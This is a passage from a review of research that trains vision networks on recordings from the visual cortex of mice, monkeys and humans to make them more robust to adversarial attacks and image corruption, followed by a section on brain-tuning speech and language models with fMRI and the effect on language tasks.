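In the 2021 experiment, Safarani and colleagues kept the number of neurons and recorded pictures fixed and varied the mix of the two tasks, from one batch of neural data for every 15 batches of labelled images to five for every one. Jain and colleagues describe the result as a steady increase in robustness as more neural data entered the training, but the amount of recorded data never changed. Safarani and colleagues trained five networks at each of 12 settings. Networks that predicted real V1 responses better were more robust, after allowing for differences in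 clean accuracy. Predicting an extra 0.1 of the explainable variance went with about 5.5 more points on the robustness score, compared with 0.03 points for networks trained on scrambled responses.

This relationship supports the visual code as the explanation for the robustness, because robustness increased with how much the network had learned about V1 and did not depend merely on having a second task. It does not show that recording more neurons would help. None of this work shows what neural data could do without a classification task during training. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no experiment that had trained a network only to imitate neural data at scale and then tested its adversarial robustness.

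To see what the network had learned, Safarani and colleagues searched for images that evoked nearly the same activity in the shared layer as a noisy picture did, while capping each image's total contrast. A tight cap concentrates the contrast where the layer is most sensitive. Images from the ordinary network reproduced much of the noise, whereas those from the co-trained network emphasized edges and the outlines of objects.

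A preference for coarse structure, the leading explanation in the mouse experiment, did not fully explain this. When Safarani and colleagues gave the original noisy picture the same mix of spatial frequencies as the reconstruction, the result had more noise and weaker edges than the reconstruction. On 70 clean photographs, the co-trained network also put more contrast into regions that a separate model predicted people would look at. According to some theories, V1 helps pick out such regions, but they stress that the link with robustness is only a correlation.

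### Deep canonical correlation analysis

Pirlot and colleagues wanted a loss that could discount noisy neurons and handle complicated relations between brain and network. Canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of responses to the same pictures, here the activity x of a network layer and the recorded neural activity y. It finds a weighted sum of the units, a·x, and a weighted sum of the neurons, b·y, that are as strongly correlated as possible across pictures. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Neurons whose activity is mostly noise get little weight.

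In the deep version, x and y each pass through their own small neural network before the sums are formed, so the relation between them can be curved as well as straight. Pirlot and colleagues used ten pairs of sums, and their loss was lowest when the ten correlations were highest. This constraint is loose because only ten numbers per picture have to agree, and training can adjust the brain's side of the comparison as well as the network's.

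They averaged the monkeys' responses over 20 repeats of each picture and applied the loss to the first block of CORnet-Z. The gain of 4.9 points was larger than the one from matching similarities. When a guess counted as correct if it fell in the right broad group, accuracy rose from 59% to 64.5%. In ResNet-50, a much stronger network, the best setting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 68.6%, and weighting the neural loss more heavily lowered accuracy. ResNet-50 was already trained with other regularizers, such as randomly flipped and rotated training images, which may have left less room for the neural loss to improve it.

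Scrambled recordings produced nearly the whole gain in CORnet-Z. Random numbers did about as well, whether they had V1's mean and spread or a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pirlot and colleagues note that the gains still followed the order of the targets from most to least brain-like, which they take as consistent with the earlier finding about statistics. However, a correlation does not depend on the mean or scale of either variable, so the two sets of random numbers are almost the same target for this loss. We can therefore learn little about V1 from the small difference between their results.

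Random numbers might help a classifier by making the networks memorize them. With only 956 pictures, the small networks could learn to link each picture to its arbitrary numbers, provided that the first block kept the pictures easy to tell apart. Having to keep them distinct would be a useful constraint with no biological content, much like the one that scrambled similarities seem to provide.

The network trained on real recordings resisted adversarial attacks better than the one trained on scrambled recordings, although the two were almost equally accurate on clean images. The attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the classification loss. Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the detailed visual code contributes to robustness even if it adds little to accuracy.

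That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The neural loss made up half of the total loss for the real data and three quarters for the scrambled data, because those settings gave the best accuracy. The networks therefore differed in more than the pairing of pictures and responses. In a supplementary comparison, which apparently used three quarters for every dataset, networks trained with the real data also did better under weaker attacks. Networks trained with random numbers did better under very strong attacks, but those attacks left the pictures hardly recognizable.

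The attack itself is a more serious problem. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, call it weak and prone to gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients it uses to choose pixel changes are misleading. A network that withstands such an attack can still be easy to fool by other means.

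### Tests of the rival explanations

Guo and colleagues used stronger attacks in a similar experiment with human EEG. They co-trained versions of ResNet-50 to recognize objects and predict the EEG of ten people looking at photographs. In their most robust design, real EEG increased adversarial robustness the most, but scrambled and random signals also increased it. Part of the benefit therefore seems to have come from regularization and part from the content of the recordings. Across 720 trained networks, those that predicted the EEG better tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. All the gains were modest, and EEG is too coarse to show whether the useful content came from V1.

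Researchers can test without recordings whether a network benefits from the brain's activity statistics. In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) varied the exponent α, which describes how fast the variance of activity patterns falls with rank. Liscai and colleagues later compared this exponent between mice and digital twins. It is about 1 in mouse V1, and an earlier study had found that forcing networks to have this value made them harder to attack. Gerum and colleagues tried many other values.

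The value of α that matches the brain, α = 1, often did not give the best results. Networks without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits, were most accurate and robust with α at about 2 to 3. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was most accurate with α below 1 and most robust to adversarial attacks with α around 3. These experiments used small networks and tested a single statistic, so other statistics of V1 activity could still matter. But the results make it less likely that a network improves just because its activity is distributed like a brain's.

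The pixel-based replacement for the mouse data also suggests that a training target need not match the brain closely. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) found a correlation of 0.83 between pixel similarities and the similarities that a predictive model gave for mouse V1. Networks trained on the raw pixel similarities became somewhat more resistant to random noise and one kind of attack, but not to adversarial changes made for another network. The much cruder thresholded version, which sets the target for most pairs to zero, improved resistance to all three. Training a network to represent most pictures as dissimilar may therefore matter more than reproducing the exact similarities.

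The most direct recent follow-up found less benefit from V1 than the original experiments did. In 2026 Jain and colleagues applied deep canonical correlation analysis to CORnet-Z again, using different recordings, from 166 V1 neurons in two macaques shown 7,250 pictures. They trained ten networks per condition, tested them on 19 kinds of image corruption and corrected for multiple comparisons. Aligning the network with V1 alone did not significantly improve its performance on any of them.

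This does not refute Pirlot and colleagues, who tested clean accuracy and adversarial attacks but not these corruptions. It is harder to reconcile with the 9 out of 14 in the 2021 experiment, though the network, the loss and the recordings were all different. Jain and colleagues also trained directly on recorded responses, and suggest that a predictive model could supply more data. They suspect that V1 itself is part of the problem, because its responses change with even tiny eye movements. When they aligned the network with V1 and two higher areas together, scrambling the recordings did reduce robustness for two of the three losses they tried.

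## Aligning vision networks with higher visual areas in monkeys and humans

Jain and colleagues suspect that V1 is a poor area to copy. If they are right, a later visual area may be a better one to copy. Several teams have aligned networks with later areas of the ventral stream, the pathway that people and monkeys use to recognize objects. It runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

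A V1 neuron responds to an edge at one small spot in the visual field. If a cup moves slightly to the left, its edges land on other spots and excite largely different V1 neurons. Moving a lamp to the other side of the cup casts new shadows, which add edges. In both cases, the IT response to the cup changes much less than the V1 response.

In Bordelon and Pehlevan's analysis, a simple learner extends what it has learned about one picture to others that evoke similar activity. A learner using V1 activity would have to learn the shifted cup almost from scratch, while one using IT activity would already treat it as a cup. A network that copied the similarities in IT activity should therefore gain a bias towards ignoring position and lighting. Pixel comparisons, which easily replaced the mouse data, could not supply this bias, because shifting a cup changes the pixels considerably.

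Recordings support this difference between areas, though it is gradual. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used neurons' responses to steer two image generators towards pictures that excited the neurons. One generator makes textures without objects, and the other makes object-like pictures. V1 and V4 neurons aligned better with the textures, while posterior IT neurons aligned with both. The IT neurons responded more to textures at first and more to objects later in the response.

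*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond V1. Of the networks it compared with macaque V1, an untrained one matched best. If a network's architecture already brings it this close to V1, training on V1 recordings may add little.

Macaques are a reasonable stand-in for people here, since *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023) describes their ventral visual cortex as supporting human-like object processing. It is less certain that IT neurons resist adversarial changes to an image, and *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) raises the possibility that some artificial networks are now as robust as those neurons.

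### Matching monkey IT

Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues aligned a network with monkey IT in work first released in 2022. They started with CORnet-S, a deeper relative of the CORnet-Z from the V1 experiments, which had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. According to MIT News, in *When computer vision works more like a brain*, they trained the network to recognize objects while making one of its layers respond as much as possible like IT neurons. They used existing recordings of monkeys looking at pictures, which Jain and colleagues describe as computer-generated images of single objects on a plain background, from ten categories such as bears, elephants and faces.

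The neural loss used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether a network and a brain find the same pictures similar. Suppose n pictures evoke activity in p network units and q neurons. For each unit and each neuron, one first subtracts the average response over all the pictures. This gives two tables, X for the network and Y for the brain, with one row per picture. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the similarity of every pair of pictures in the network and in the brain. In its simplest, linear form,

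CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if the two sets of similarities are the same apart from an overall scale, and 0 if no unit is correlated with any neuron. The network is trained to increase it. CKA is closely related to the similarity loss that Li and colleagues used with mice, but it scores all pairs of pictures together instead of one pair at a time. It is stricter than deep canonical correlation analysis, because training cannot reweight the neurons to make the match easier.

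CKA has a known flaw, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. With few pictures and many units, it can be high even for unrelated data. For independent random numbers its value is about

1 / √((1 + n/p)(1 + n/q)).

With 1,000 units and 168 neurons, pure noise gives a CKA of about 0.86 on 50 pictures but only 0.11 on 3,200. A high CKA on a small set of pictures is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything from a brain. Testing the network on new pictures and comparing it with a network that had no neural training is more informative.

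Dapello and colleagues made that comparison, using an ordinary network of similar size. The aligned network matched the IT recordings better, as it was trained to do. It also better matched recordings from another monkey whose data was not used in training, even for new pictures. So it had learned something about monkey IT in general, not only features specific to the neurons it was trained on.

The aligned network also behaved more like people in that it tended to classify a picture correctly when they did and to fail when they failed. Error consistency is a standard measure of this agreement that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If a network and a person are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5.

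Networks that match neurons better do not necessarily make more human-like errors. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found that neural and behavioural scores had an average correlation of only 0.198 across 80 networks, and some of the correlations were negative. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks also still make different errors from people. Dapello and colleagues changed the neural match by training and saw behaviour change with it, which is better evidence of a link than a correlation across existing networks.

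The aligned network classified more pictures correctly under adversarial attack. Stronger attacks could still fool it, although DiCarlo points out that such attacks can fool people too.

Comparing the aligned network with an ordinary one cannot by itself show that the IT data caused these gains, because the aligned network also had an extra constraint during training. The result with the second monkey makes it less likely that the gains came only from having an extra constraint, but doesn't rule this out, since training that makes a network more robust can also make it more brain-like. DiCarlo's team named alignment at several stages of visual processing as a key next step.

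### V1, V4 and IT together

In 2026, Jain and colleagues trained CORnet-Z, a network whose blocks correspond to successive visual areas, on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 while aligning its V1, V4 and IT blocks with recordings from those areas. The V4 and IT data came from 88 and 168 recording sites, respectively. *Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral Visual Stream via Relative Position Predictivity* (2025) describes the images used to collect these data as 3,200 computer-generated scenes, each showing one of 64 objects on a random natural background. The objects belonged to eight categories and varied in position, size and pose, so the recordings reflect a tolerance to these changes that V1 lacks.

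In each aligned block, one small network condensed the block's activity into ten numbers and another did the same for the recorded responses. The neural loss compared these two summaries. Jain and colleagues tried three versions of this loss, starting with deep canonical correlation analysis (deep CCA), which Pirlot and colleagues had used with V1.

InfoNCE (information noise-contrastive estimation) turns the comparison into a matching game. Given the network's summary of a picture, the right brain summary should be easy to pick out from the others in the same batch of 50 pictures. The loss is

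L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) ],

where z is the network's summary, z⁺ is the brain summary for the same picture, and s is their cosine similarity. The sum runs over all the summaries in the batch except z itself. The constant τ, here 0.5, sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

The main term in VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization) is the squared distance between the two summaries of the same picture, with no comparison to the rest of the batch. Both small networks could minimize this term alone by giving the same ten numbers for every picture, which would be useless. A second term therefore penalizes summaries that vary too little from picture to picture, and a third penalizes correlations among the ten numbers, so that they don't all carry the same information.

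All three losses constrain the classifier more loosely than CKA does, because training can adjust the brain's summary as well as the network's. Jain and colleagues also used all the neural data for training, so unlike Dapello and colleagues, they could not check whether their networks had become more monkey-like on new pictures.

They tested robustness on 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each condition they trained ten networks from different random seeds, and they paired each aligned network with an ordinary one that had the same initial weights and order of training pictures. Comparing these pairs removes much of the random variation between training runs. They chose the weight of the neural loss by accuracy on clean pictures, so they did not select the settings that happened to look most robust.

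With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would come out positive by chance. Jain and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. The table shows the results that remained positive after this correction.

| Loss | Areas aligned | Corruptions with a significant gain | Effect of scrambling the recordings |
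|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA | V1 | None | Not reported |
| Deep CCA | V4 | None | Not reported |
| Deep CCA | IT | Pixelation, JPEG compression | Not reported |
| Deep CCA | V1, V4 and IT | None | Much less robust on all 19 |
| InfoNCE | V1, V4 and IT | Contrast | None |
| VICReg | V1, V4 and IT | Contrast, fog, frost, saturation | Significantly less robust on 9 |

The abstract reports gains on two corruptions for InfoNCE, but in the detailed results only the gain on contrast survived correction for multiple tests, and the others are described as trends. The count of four for VICReg also depends somewhat on the correction used. Jain and colleagues corrected for 19 tests within each loss, and correcting across all three losses at once would make the frost and saturation results borderline.

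Jain and colleagues' experiments do not establish that alignment with several areas is better than alignment with one, although the paper presents it that way. Deep CCA was the only loss they tried with both IT alone and all three areas. It improved performance on two corruptions with IT alone and on none with the three areas together. VICReg might also have done as well or better with IT alone. Its lead over the other losses is uncertain too, because the paper compared the networks trained with each loss only with the ordinary network, not with each other.

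With deep CCA, training on the real recordings did not make the network significantly more robust than an ordinary one, while training on scrambled recordings made it much less robust. This shows only that mismatched data do harm. The VICReg results are better evidence that matched data help. The network trained with real data was more robust on contrast, fog and frost than both the ordinary network and the one trained with scrambled data, so the content of the recordings seems to have mattered.

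InfoNCE did equally well with scrambled data, so what the monkeys' neurons encoded cannot explain its gain on contrast. Memorization may partly explain the result, because InfoNCE only requires each picture to have a recognizable partner, and a network can memorize arbitrary partners. The explanation is incomplete because a network could also memorize arbitrary pairs under the other two losses, yet scrambling harmed both.

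The networks classified only about 45% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 1% expected from guessing and 68% for ResNet-50 in Pirlot and colleagues' experiment. Jain and colleagues expected this from such a shallow network, which they had chosen because its layers are easy to match with brain areas. An experiment like this can show whether the content of the recordings affects robustness when everything else stays the same. But it provides little evidence about strong networks, where the gain in robustness might disappear, as most of the accuracy gain from V1 data did in ResNet-50.

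CORnet-Z is a small network that learned from 45,000 tiny pictures, so it may lack the features it needs to represent objects as IT does. Jain and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their results were weaker than those of Dapello and colleagues, whose network was deeper and had already trained on ImageNet. Another possible reason is that Dapello and colleagues used simpler pictures, which may have evoked more consistent responses. The ten seeds measure variation between training runs, but every run used recordings from the same few animals, so it remains unclear how well the result generalizes.

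### Human EEG

Human recordings avoid surgery and can cover many more pictures, but are less detailed. Researchers were already guiding vision networks with EEG in 2017, according to *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The most thorough test of robustness is a 2024 experiment by Guo and colleagues. Real EEG helped more than scrambled or random signals, but those helped too.

The ten participants saw each of 16,540 photographs, covering 1,654 kinds of object, four times. Guo and colleagues used recordings from 17 electrodes at the back of the head, with 100 measurements from each over one second, so the network had to predict 1,700 numbers for each photograph. They started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and added a branch for predicting EEG. They tried 24 designs, varying the type of branch and which of the network's four blocks fed into it. Training each design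 on each participant's data with three random seeds gave the 720 networks in which better EEG prediction correlated with larger gains in robustness.

The correlation between their best network's predictions and the EEG peaked at 0.32, about a tenth of a second after the photograph appeared. Prediction accuracy between 0.09 and 0.14 seconds was also the most closely related to robustness. The networks best predicted the electrodes at the back of the head, over the early visual areas. However, accuracy for those slightly further forward was more strongly related to robustness, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that later stages of visual processing contribute more.

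This fits the case for higher areas only loosely, because each electrode picks up signals from several places in the brain. The relationship across the 720 networks could also come from their designs, rather than from better EEG prediction making a network more robust. Designs that used both the third and fourth blocks tended to do well at both predicting EEG and resisting attacks. A relationship among networks of the same design would be more convincing.

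The gains were modest but held for all three attacks that Guo and colleagues tried. Even scrambled EEG helped, and they asked which statistical features of neural signals explain this. The V1 experiments had left that question open too.

### Human fMRI, one area at a time

Although functional MRI can't follow activity within a tenth of a second, it can separate one visual area from another. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used this in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* to test directly whether later areas provide a better prior. They trained a separate classifier with data from each of seven areas (V1, V2, V4 and four later ones).

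The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people looked at thousands of everyday photographs in a powerful scanner. For the main results, Shao and colleagues used the participant with the cleanest data, who had seen 9,841 different pictures, most of them three times. They trained a ResNet18 to predict each area's responses, using 8,859 pictures for training and the other 982 for testing. They then used it to predict responses to new photographs, as in the mouse experiment and one of the monkey experiments. The classifier, another ResNet18, learned to recognize 50 ImageNet categories and reproduce the predicted brain responses at the same time.

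Shao and colleagues attacked the finished classifiers with projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels in many small steps to increase the network's error while keeping the total change within a limit. Every brain-guided network resisted these attacks better than the controls did. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, V4 helped more, and three later areas helped more still. The most robust network used data from TO, an area at the junction of the temporal and occipital lobes. The ranking was consistent across four other attacks and similar with data from three other participants. It also held on CIFAR-100, though with smaller gains, and when the researchers reused the networks' features to caption pictures.

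The experiment had four control networks. One was trained without a neural loss. Another was trained to match the output of a predictor with random weights, which is one of the controls missing from the mouse experiment. The other two used the trained V1 and TO predictors but gave them a different image from the one the classifier received. All four networks were similarly easy to fool.

In the EEG experiment, by contrast, scrambled data improved robustness. The difference may come from how the two teams scrambled. Guo and colleagues shuffled a fixed set of EEG recordings, so each photograph kept the same wrong response, which a network could memorize. Shao and colleagues appear to have drawn a new mismatched picture each time, so their network would have had nothing to memorize and could do no better than predict the average response, which puts little demand on its features. The random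 predictor is a harder test because it always gives the same output for the same picture. But untrained networks tend to give similar outputs for different pictures, so even this target may have been easy to match.

Brain guidance changed which image features the networks relied on, as well as their robustness. Shao and colleagues tested the networks on pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli. People nearly always classify such pictures by outline. The control networks mostly used texture, while the brain-guided networks used outline more often, especially those guided by later areas. This is unusually direct evidence of a changed inductive bias, because a llama in an ordinary photograph has both the outline and the texture of a llama, and the labels alone do not determine which one a network should use.

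Shao and colleagues trained five more networks with different amounts of weight decay, an ordinary form of regularization that makes a network's output change more smoothly with its input. These networks became smoother and somewhat more robust, but did not shift towards outlines as much as the networks guided by later areas. At the same level of smoothness, they were also easier to fool with attacks designed for another network.

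The ranking of the areas is less certain than the overall benefit of brain guidance. TO had a higher noise ceiling and a more accurate predictor than the other areas, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage could come from cleaner data. TO is also best known for responding to motion, so it's surprising that it helped most with recognizing objects in still pictures. Adding noise to the TO data until its predictor was only as accurate as the others would test whether cleaner data explains the advantage.

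The position of the neural loss also biases the comparison towards later areas. Shao and colleagues placed it after the last convolutional block for every area, including V1. Federer and colleagues had already found that constraining a network's late layers with V1 data lowers its accuracy. It would be fairer to align each area with the layer that suits it best. V1's contribution is also unclear, because fMRI is so slow that V1 signals may include feedback from higher areas.

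*Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* also used fMRI, but tested how well networks matched the brain rather than how robust they were. It trained separate networks on fMRI data from three people. These networks also matched other people's brains better, in both fMRI and EEG, so some of what they learned was common to different brains, as with the second monkey.

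### What the networks inherit from higher areas

In their retitled 2025 revision, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to how the brain arranges categories. Responses to all pictures of dogs form a cloud of points, or manifold, in the space of possible activity patterns. In later visual areas, the clouds for different categories are more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary, so a small change to a picture of a dog is less likely to push the response into the cloud for cats.

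The brain-guided networks acquired these properties, which predicted how much robustness each network gained. Shao and colleagues then trained networks on the brain's category manifolds alone, and the later areas again gave larger gains. This is a stronger test than a correlation because it isolates one property of the brain data, which was enough to reproduce the pattern.

Shao and colleagues' 2026 experiments show that such a test is needed, because even a nearly perfect correlation across a handful of networks can fail to identify a cause. Besides low spatial frequencies, they examined a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people depend on to recognize objects. Across their networks, reliance on this band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. But new networks trained to rely on the band were less robust than ordinary ones.

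Shao and colleagues argue that the gains come from information found only in the ventral stream, since random and mismatched targets did not help. But none of the controls used another well-organized target, such as the features of a trained vision network, so they do not show that the information is found only there. If the useful part of the brain data is a tidy arrangement of categories, labels might also supply it.

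*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* makes it a serious possibility that coarse labels could substitute for neural recordings. Its networks learned to sort pictures into a few broad categories, without any brain data. With as few as eight categories, they matched human and monkey brains as well as or better than a network trained on 1,000 categories. The labels could even come from another network. These results don't cover robustness, so coarse labels may still be a poor substitute for recordings when someone attacks the network.

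The comparison is now practical because the same work uses a monkey dataset with recordings from V1, V4 and IT for 22,248 images, about seven times as many images as in the V4 and IT data of "Monkey upload". One could align a network with the IT recordings, train a second network on coarse labels for the same images, and test both with adversarial attacks. If the first network proved more robust, the IT recordings would have provided useful information beyond broad categories.

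## Fine-tuning speech and language models on human brain scans

In most of the vision experiments, researchers trained a network on its task and on brain data at the same time. Speech and language researchers usually take a pretrained model instead and continue training it on brain responses. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) named this method brain-tuning in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*.

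Brain-tuning trains models only to predict brain responses, so its effect on language tasks has to be tested separately. There is strong evidence that it improves brain prediction, but the evidence that it improves language performance is mixed. An ordinary text model also seems able to provide much of the same benefit.

### An early experiment with text

In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) had already fine-tuned a text model on brain recordings. The model, BERT, had learned to fill in missing words in text from books and Wikipedia. Nine people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in an fMRI scanner, one word every half second. Eight people, including some of those nine, read it during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity with millisecond precision.

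Schwartz and colleagues gave BERT the 20 words before each fMRI image and used a linear layer to turn its output into a predicted brain response. They trained only the linear layer in one version and BERT's weights as well in the other. The second version predicted brain activity better, especially in language areas. They also fine-tuned BERT on one person's scans and then fitted only a new linear layer for each of the other people. This model also predicted brain activity better than the original BERT, so some of what it had learned from one reader applied to others.

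They then ran two tuned models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. These are five of the scores:

| Test | Original BERT | Tuned on MEG first | Tuned on MEG and fMRI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 57.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 93.0 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
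| Does one sentence imply the other? | 61.0 | 65.4 | 62.0 |

Scores on the last two tests rose by 1.0 to 4.4 points, but most of the other scores barely changed. Schwartz and colleagues concluded only that the tuning does no harm. That caution was sensible, because they took the original BERT's scores from published results instead of rerunning the tests and did not test a version tuned on scrambled recordings.

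### The procedure

Moussa and colleagues studied speech models, which predict activity in the brain's language areas fairly well. Earlier research had found that these models do so mainly through low-level features of the sound, such as which speech sounds follow one another, rather than through meaning. Training on brain recordings might help them capture more of the meaning.

Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 90 million parameters each: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, the half that turns sound into features. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on 960 hours of audio by predicting hidden stretches of it, while Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts. The fMRI data came from eight people who each listened to 27 podcast stories, totaling 6.4 hours, while a scanner imaged their brains every two seconds.

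For Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, one training step works like this:

1. The model receives the 16 seconds of audio that lead up to a given moment. The procedure allows for a delay of up to ten seconds between the sound and the fMRI response, because blood flow reacts slowly.
2. Convolutional layers cut the audio into slices of 20 milliseconds. Twelve transformer layers, which use attention to combine information across slices, then represent each slice as a list of 768 numbers.
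3. A pooling layer averages these lists over the whole clip.
4. A projection head, which is a single linear layer, turns the average into a predicted response for every voxel. A voxel is one of the small cubes of tissue that make up an fMRI image.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded response.

If oᵢ is the list for slice i, N is the number of slices, and W and b are the weights of the head, the prediction and the loss are

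ŷ = W · (1/N) Σᵢ oᵢ + b,  L = Σ_v (y_v − ŷ_v)²,

where the second sum runs over voxels. Moussa and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and trained the transformer layers and the head. They kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person in the auditory cortex and the language areas. Most of these lay in the language areas, which are much larger.

With 40,000 voxels, the head has about 31 million weights, a third as many as the speech model. A head that large can do much of the fitting on its own, so a low training loss does not show that the speech model has changed. To measure the change, Moussa and colleagues discarded the head after training, froze the tuned model and fitted a new linear map from its features to the brain scans. They did the same with the original model and compared the two on a story that neither had been trained on.

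### Combining several people

Moussa and colleagues had to tune a separate model for each person, because brains differ in shape and one person's voxels do not correspond to another's. Moussa and Toneva (2025) removed this restriction in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. They used standard software to project each person's data onto a common cortical surface and a shared atlas of brain regions, so everyone's responses had the same set of about 30,000 positions and a single projection head could serve all of them.

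During training, the model processes a batch of audio, predicts one person's response and updates its weights, then does the same for the next person. Averaging responses across people, or averaging their losses before each update, worked less well. Moussa and Toneva suggest that averaging discards informative differences between individuals.

They also changed fewer weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a full update changes 589,824 numbers, while a rank-8 update needs only 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288. Higher ranks, or training all the weights, gave no further improvement. The best loss depended on the amount of data. With six hours or less, a loss that rewards correlation across voxels did better than squared error, but training with squared error benefited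 more from additional recordings.

### Better prediction of brains

In the 2024 experiment, brain-tuning made Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT about 30% better at predicting activity in the higher language areas. It did not significantly improve Whisper's predictions, or any model's predictions of activity in the primary auditory cortex, where the brain processes the sound itself.

The tuned models also relied less on low-level sound features. To measure this, Moussa and colleagues removed everything that a given sound feature could linearly predict from a model's activity, then checked how well the remainder predicted brain activity. If the prediction score fell from 0.30 to 0.12, for example, the sound feature accounted for 60% of the original score. Brain-tuning lowered this percentage in the higher language areas for all three models, including Whisper.

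The version tuned on several people did better still. Moussa and Toneva tuned it on three people who had each heard about 16 hours of stories, then tested it on other people. It needed only a fifth of a new person's data to match the original model's performance with all of it, whereas models tuned on one person needed about two fifths. With all the data, the improvement was up to 50%. It also predicted the responses of 16 people in another laboratory's dataset better than the original model did.

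This resembles the result for the digital twin's shared core, which needed much less data from a new mouse. In both cases, recordings from some brains gave the model a useful prior for predicting other brains. A comparable test for language would vary the number of labelled examples to see whether a brain-tuned model needs fewer of them to learn a language task.

In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the improvement requires brain data. They tuned another speech model, WavLM, on fMRI from three people with 18 to 20 hours of stories each, which improved average prediction across the cortex by 12.5%. They then repeated the training, replacing the fMRI targets with the internal activity of LLaMA, a text model with 33 billion parameters. This version improved brain prediction by 11.1%, so an ordinary language model could supply nearly nine tenths of the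 gain without any training on brain recordings.

A later comparison gives clearer evidence for the value of the brain data. When Moussa and Toneva tuned Wav2vec 2.0 on Llama 2's activations, it became better at predicting activity in the brain's language areas, but the gains levelled off as the data increased, and it predicted less well than the brain-tuned version at every amount of data. Further training on the audio of the stories alone did not improve prediction.

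Tuning also involves a trade-off between brain areas. In Vattikonda and colleagues' recordings, the auditory cortex had 1,300 to 2,700 voxels out of more than 80,000, so it had little influence on the loss, and predictions for its early areas got worse. Tuning a model on the auditory cortex alone improved prediction there by 5.5%, compared with 4% after tuning on the whole cortex. It also improved prediction in the rest of the cortex by 11%, not far below the 13% from tuning on everything. Much of what a speech model learns from fMRI is therefore not specific to one area. It is not specific to one listener either, since each model improved prediction by at least 7% for the two people it wasn't tuned on.

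### Performance on speech and language tasks

Moussa and colleagues tested their models on six tasks, using speech they had not used for brain-tuning. For speech recognition, they retrained the whole model. For the other five tasks, they froze the model, trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity, and averaged the scores over layers.

| Task | What the model has to identify | Change after brain-tuning |
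|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | Which of 39 phonemes occur in a clip | Better, with one of the two largest gains |
| Sentence type | Which of three kinds of test sentence someone is reading | Better, with one of the two largest gains |
| Spoken requests | Which of 46 actions a request calls for, such as setting an alarm | Better |
| Single words | Which of 35 commands someone said | Better |
| Speech recognition | The spoken words in order (Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT only) | Better |
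| Emotion | Which of six emotions an actor expresses | Slightly better for one model, slightly worse for two |

The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. Recognizing emotion depends heavily on tone of voice, so knowledge of meaning should help least on that task.

Whisper's encoder improved greatly on these tasks, partly because the original often did little better than chance. Yet brain-tuning had not significantly improved its predictions of activity in the language areas, so a model can get better at the tasks without a significant improvement in predicting brain activity.

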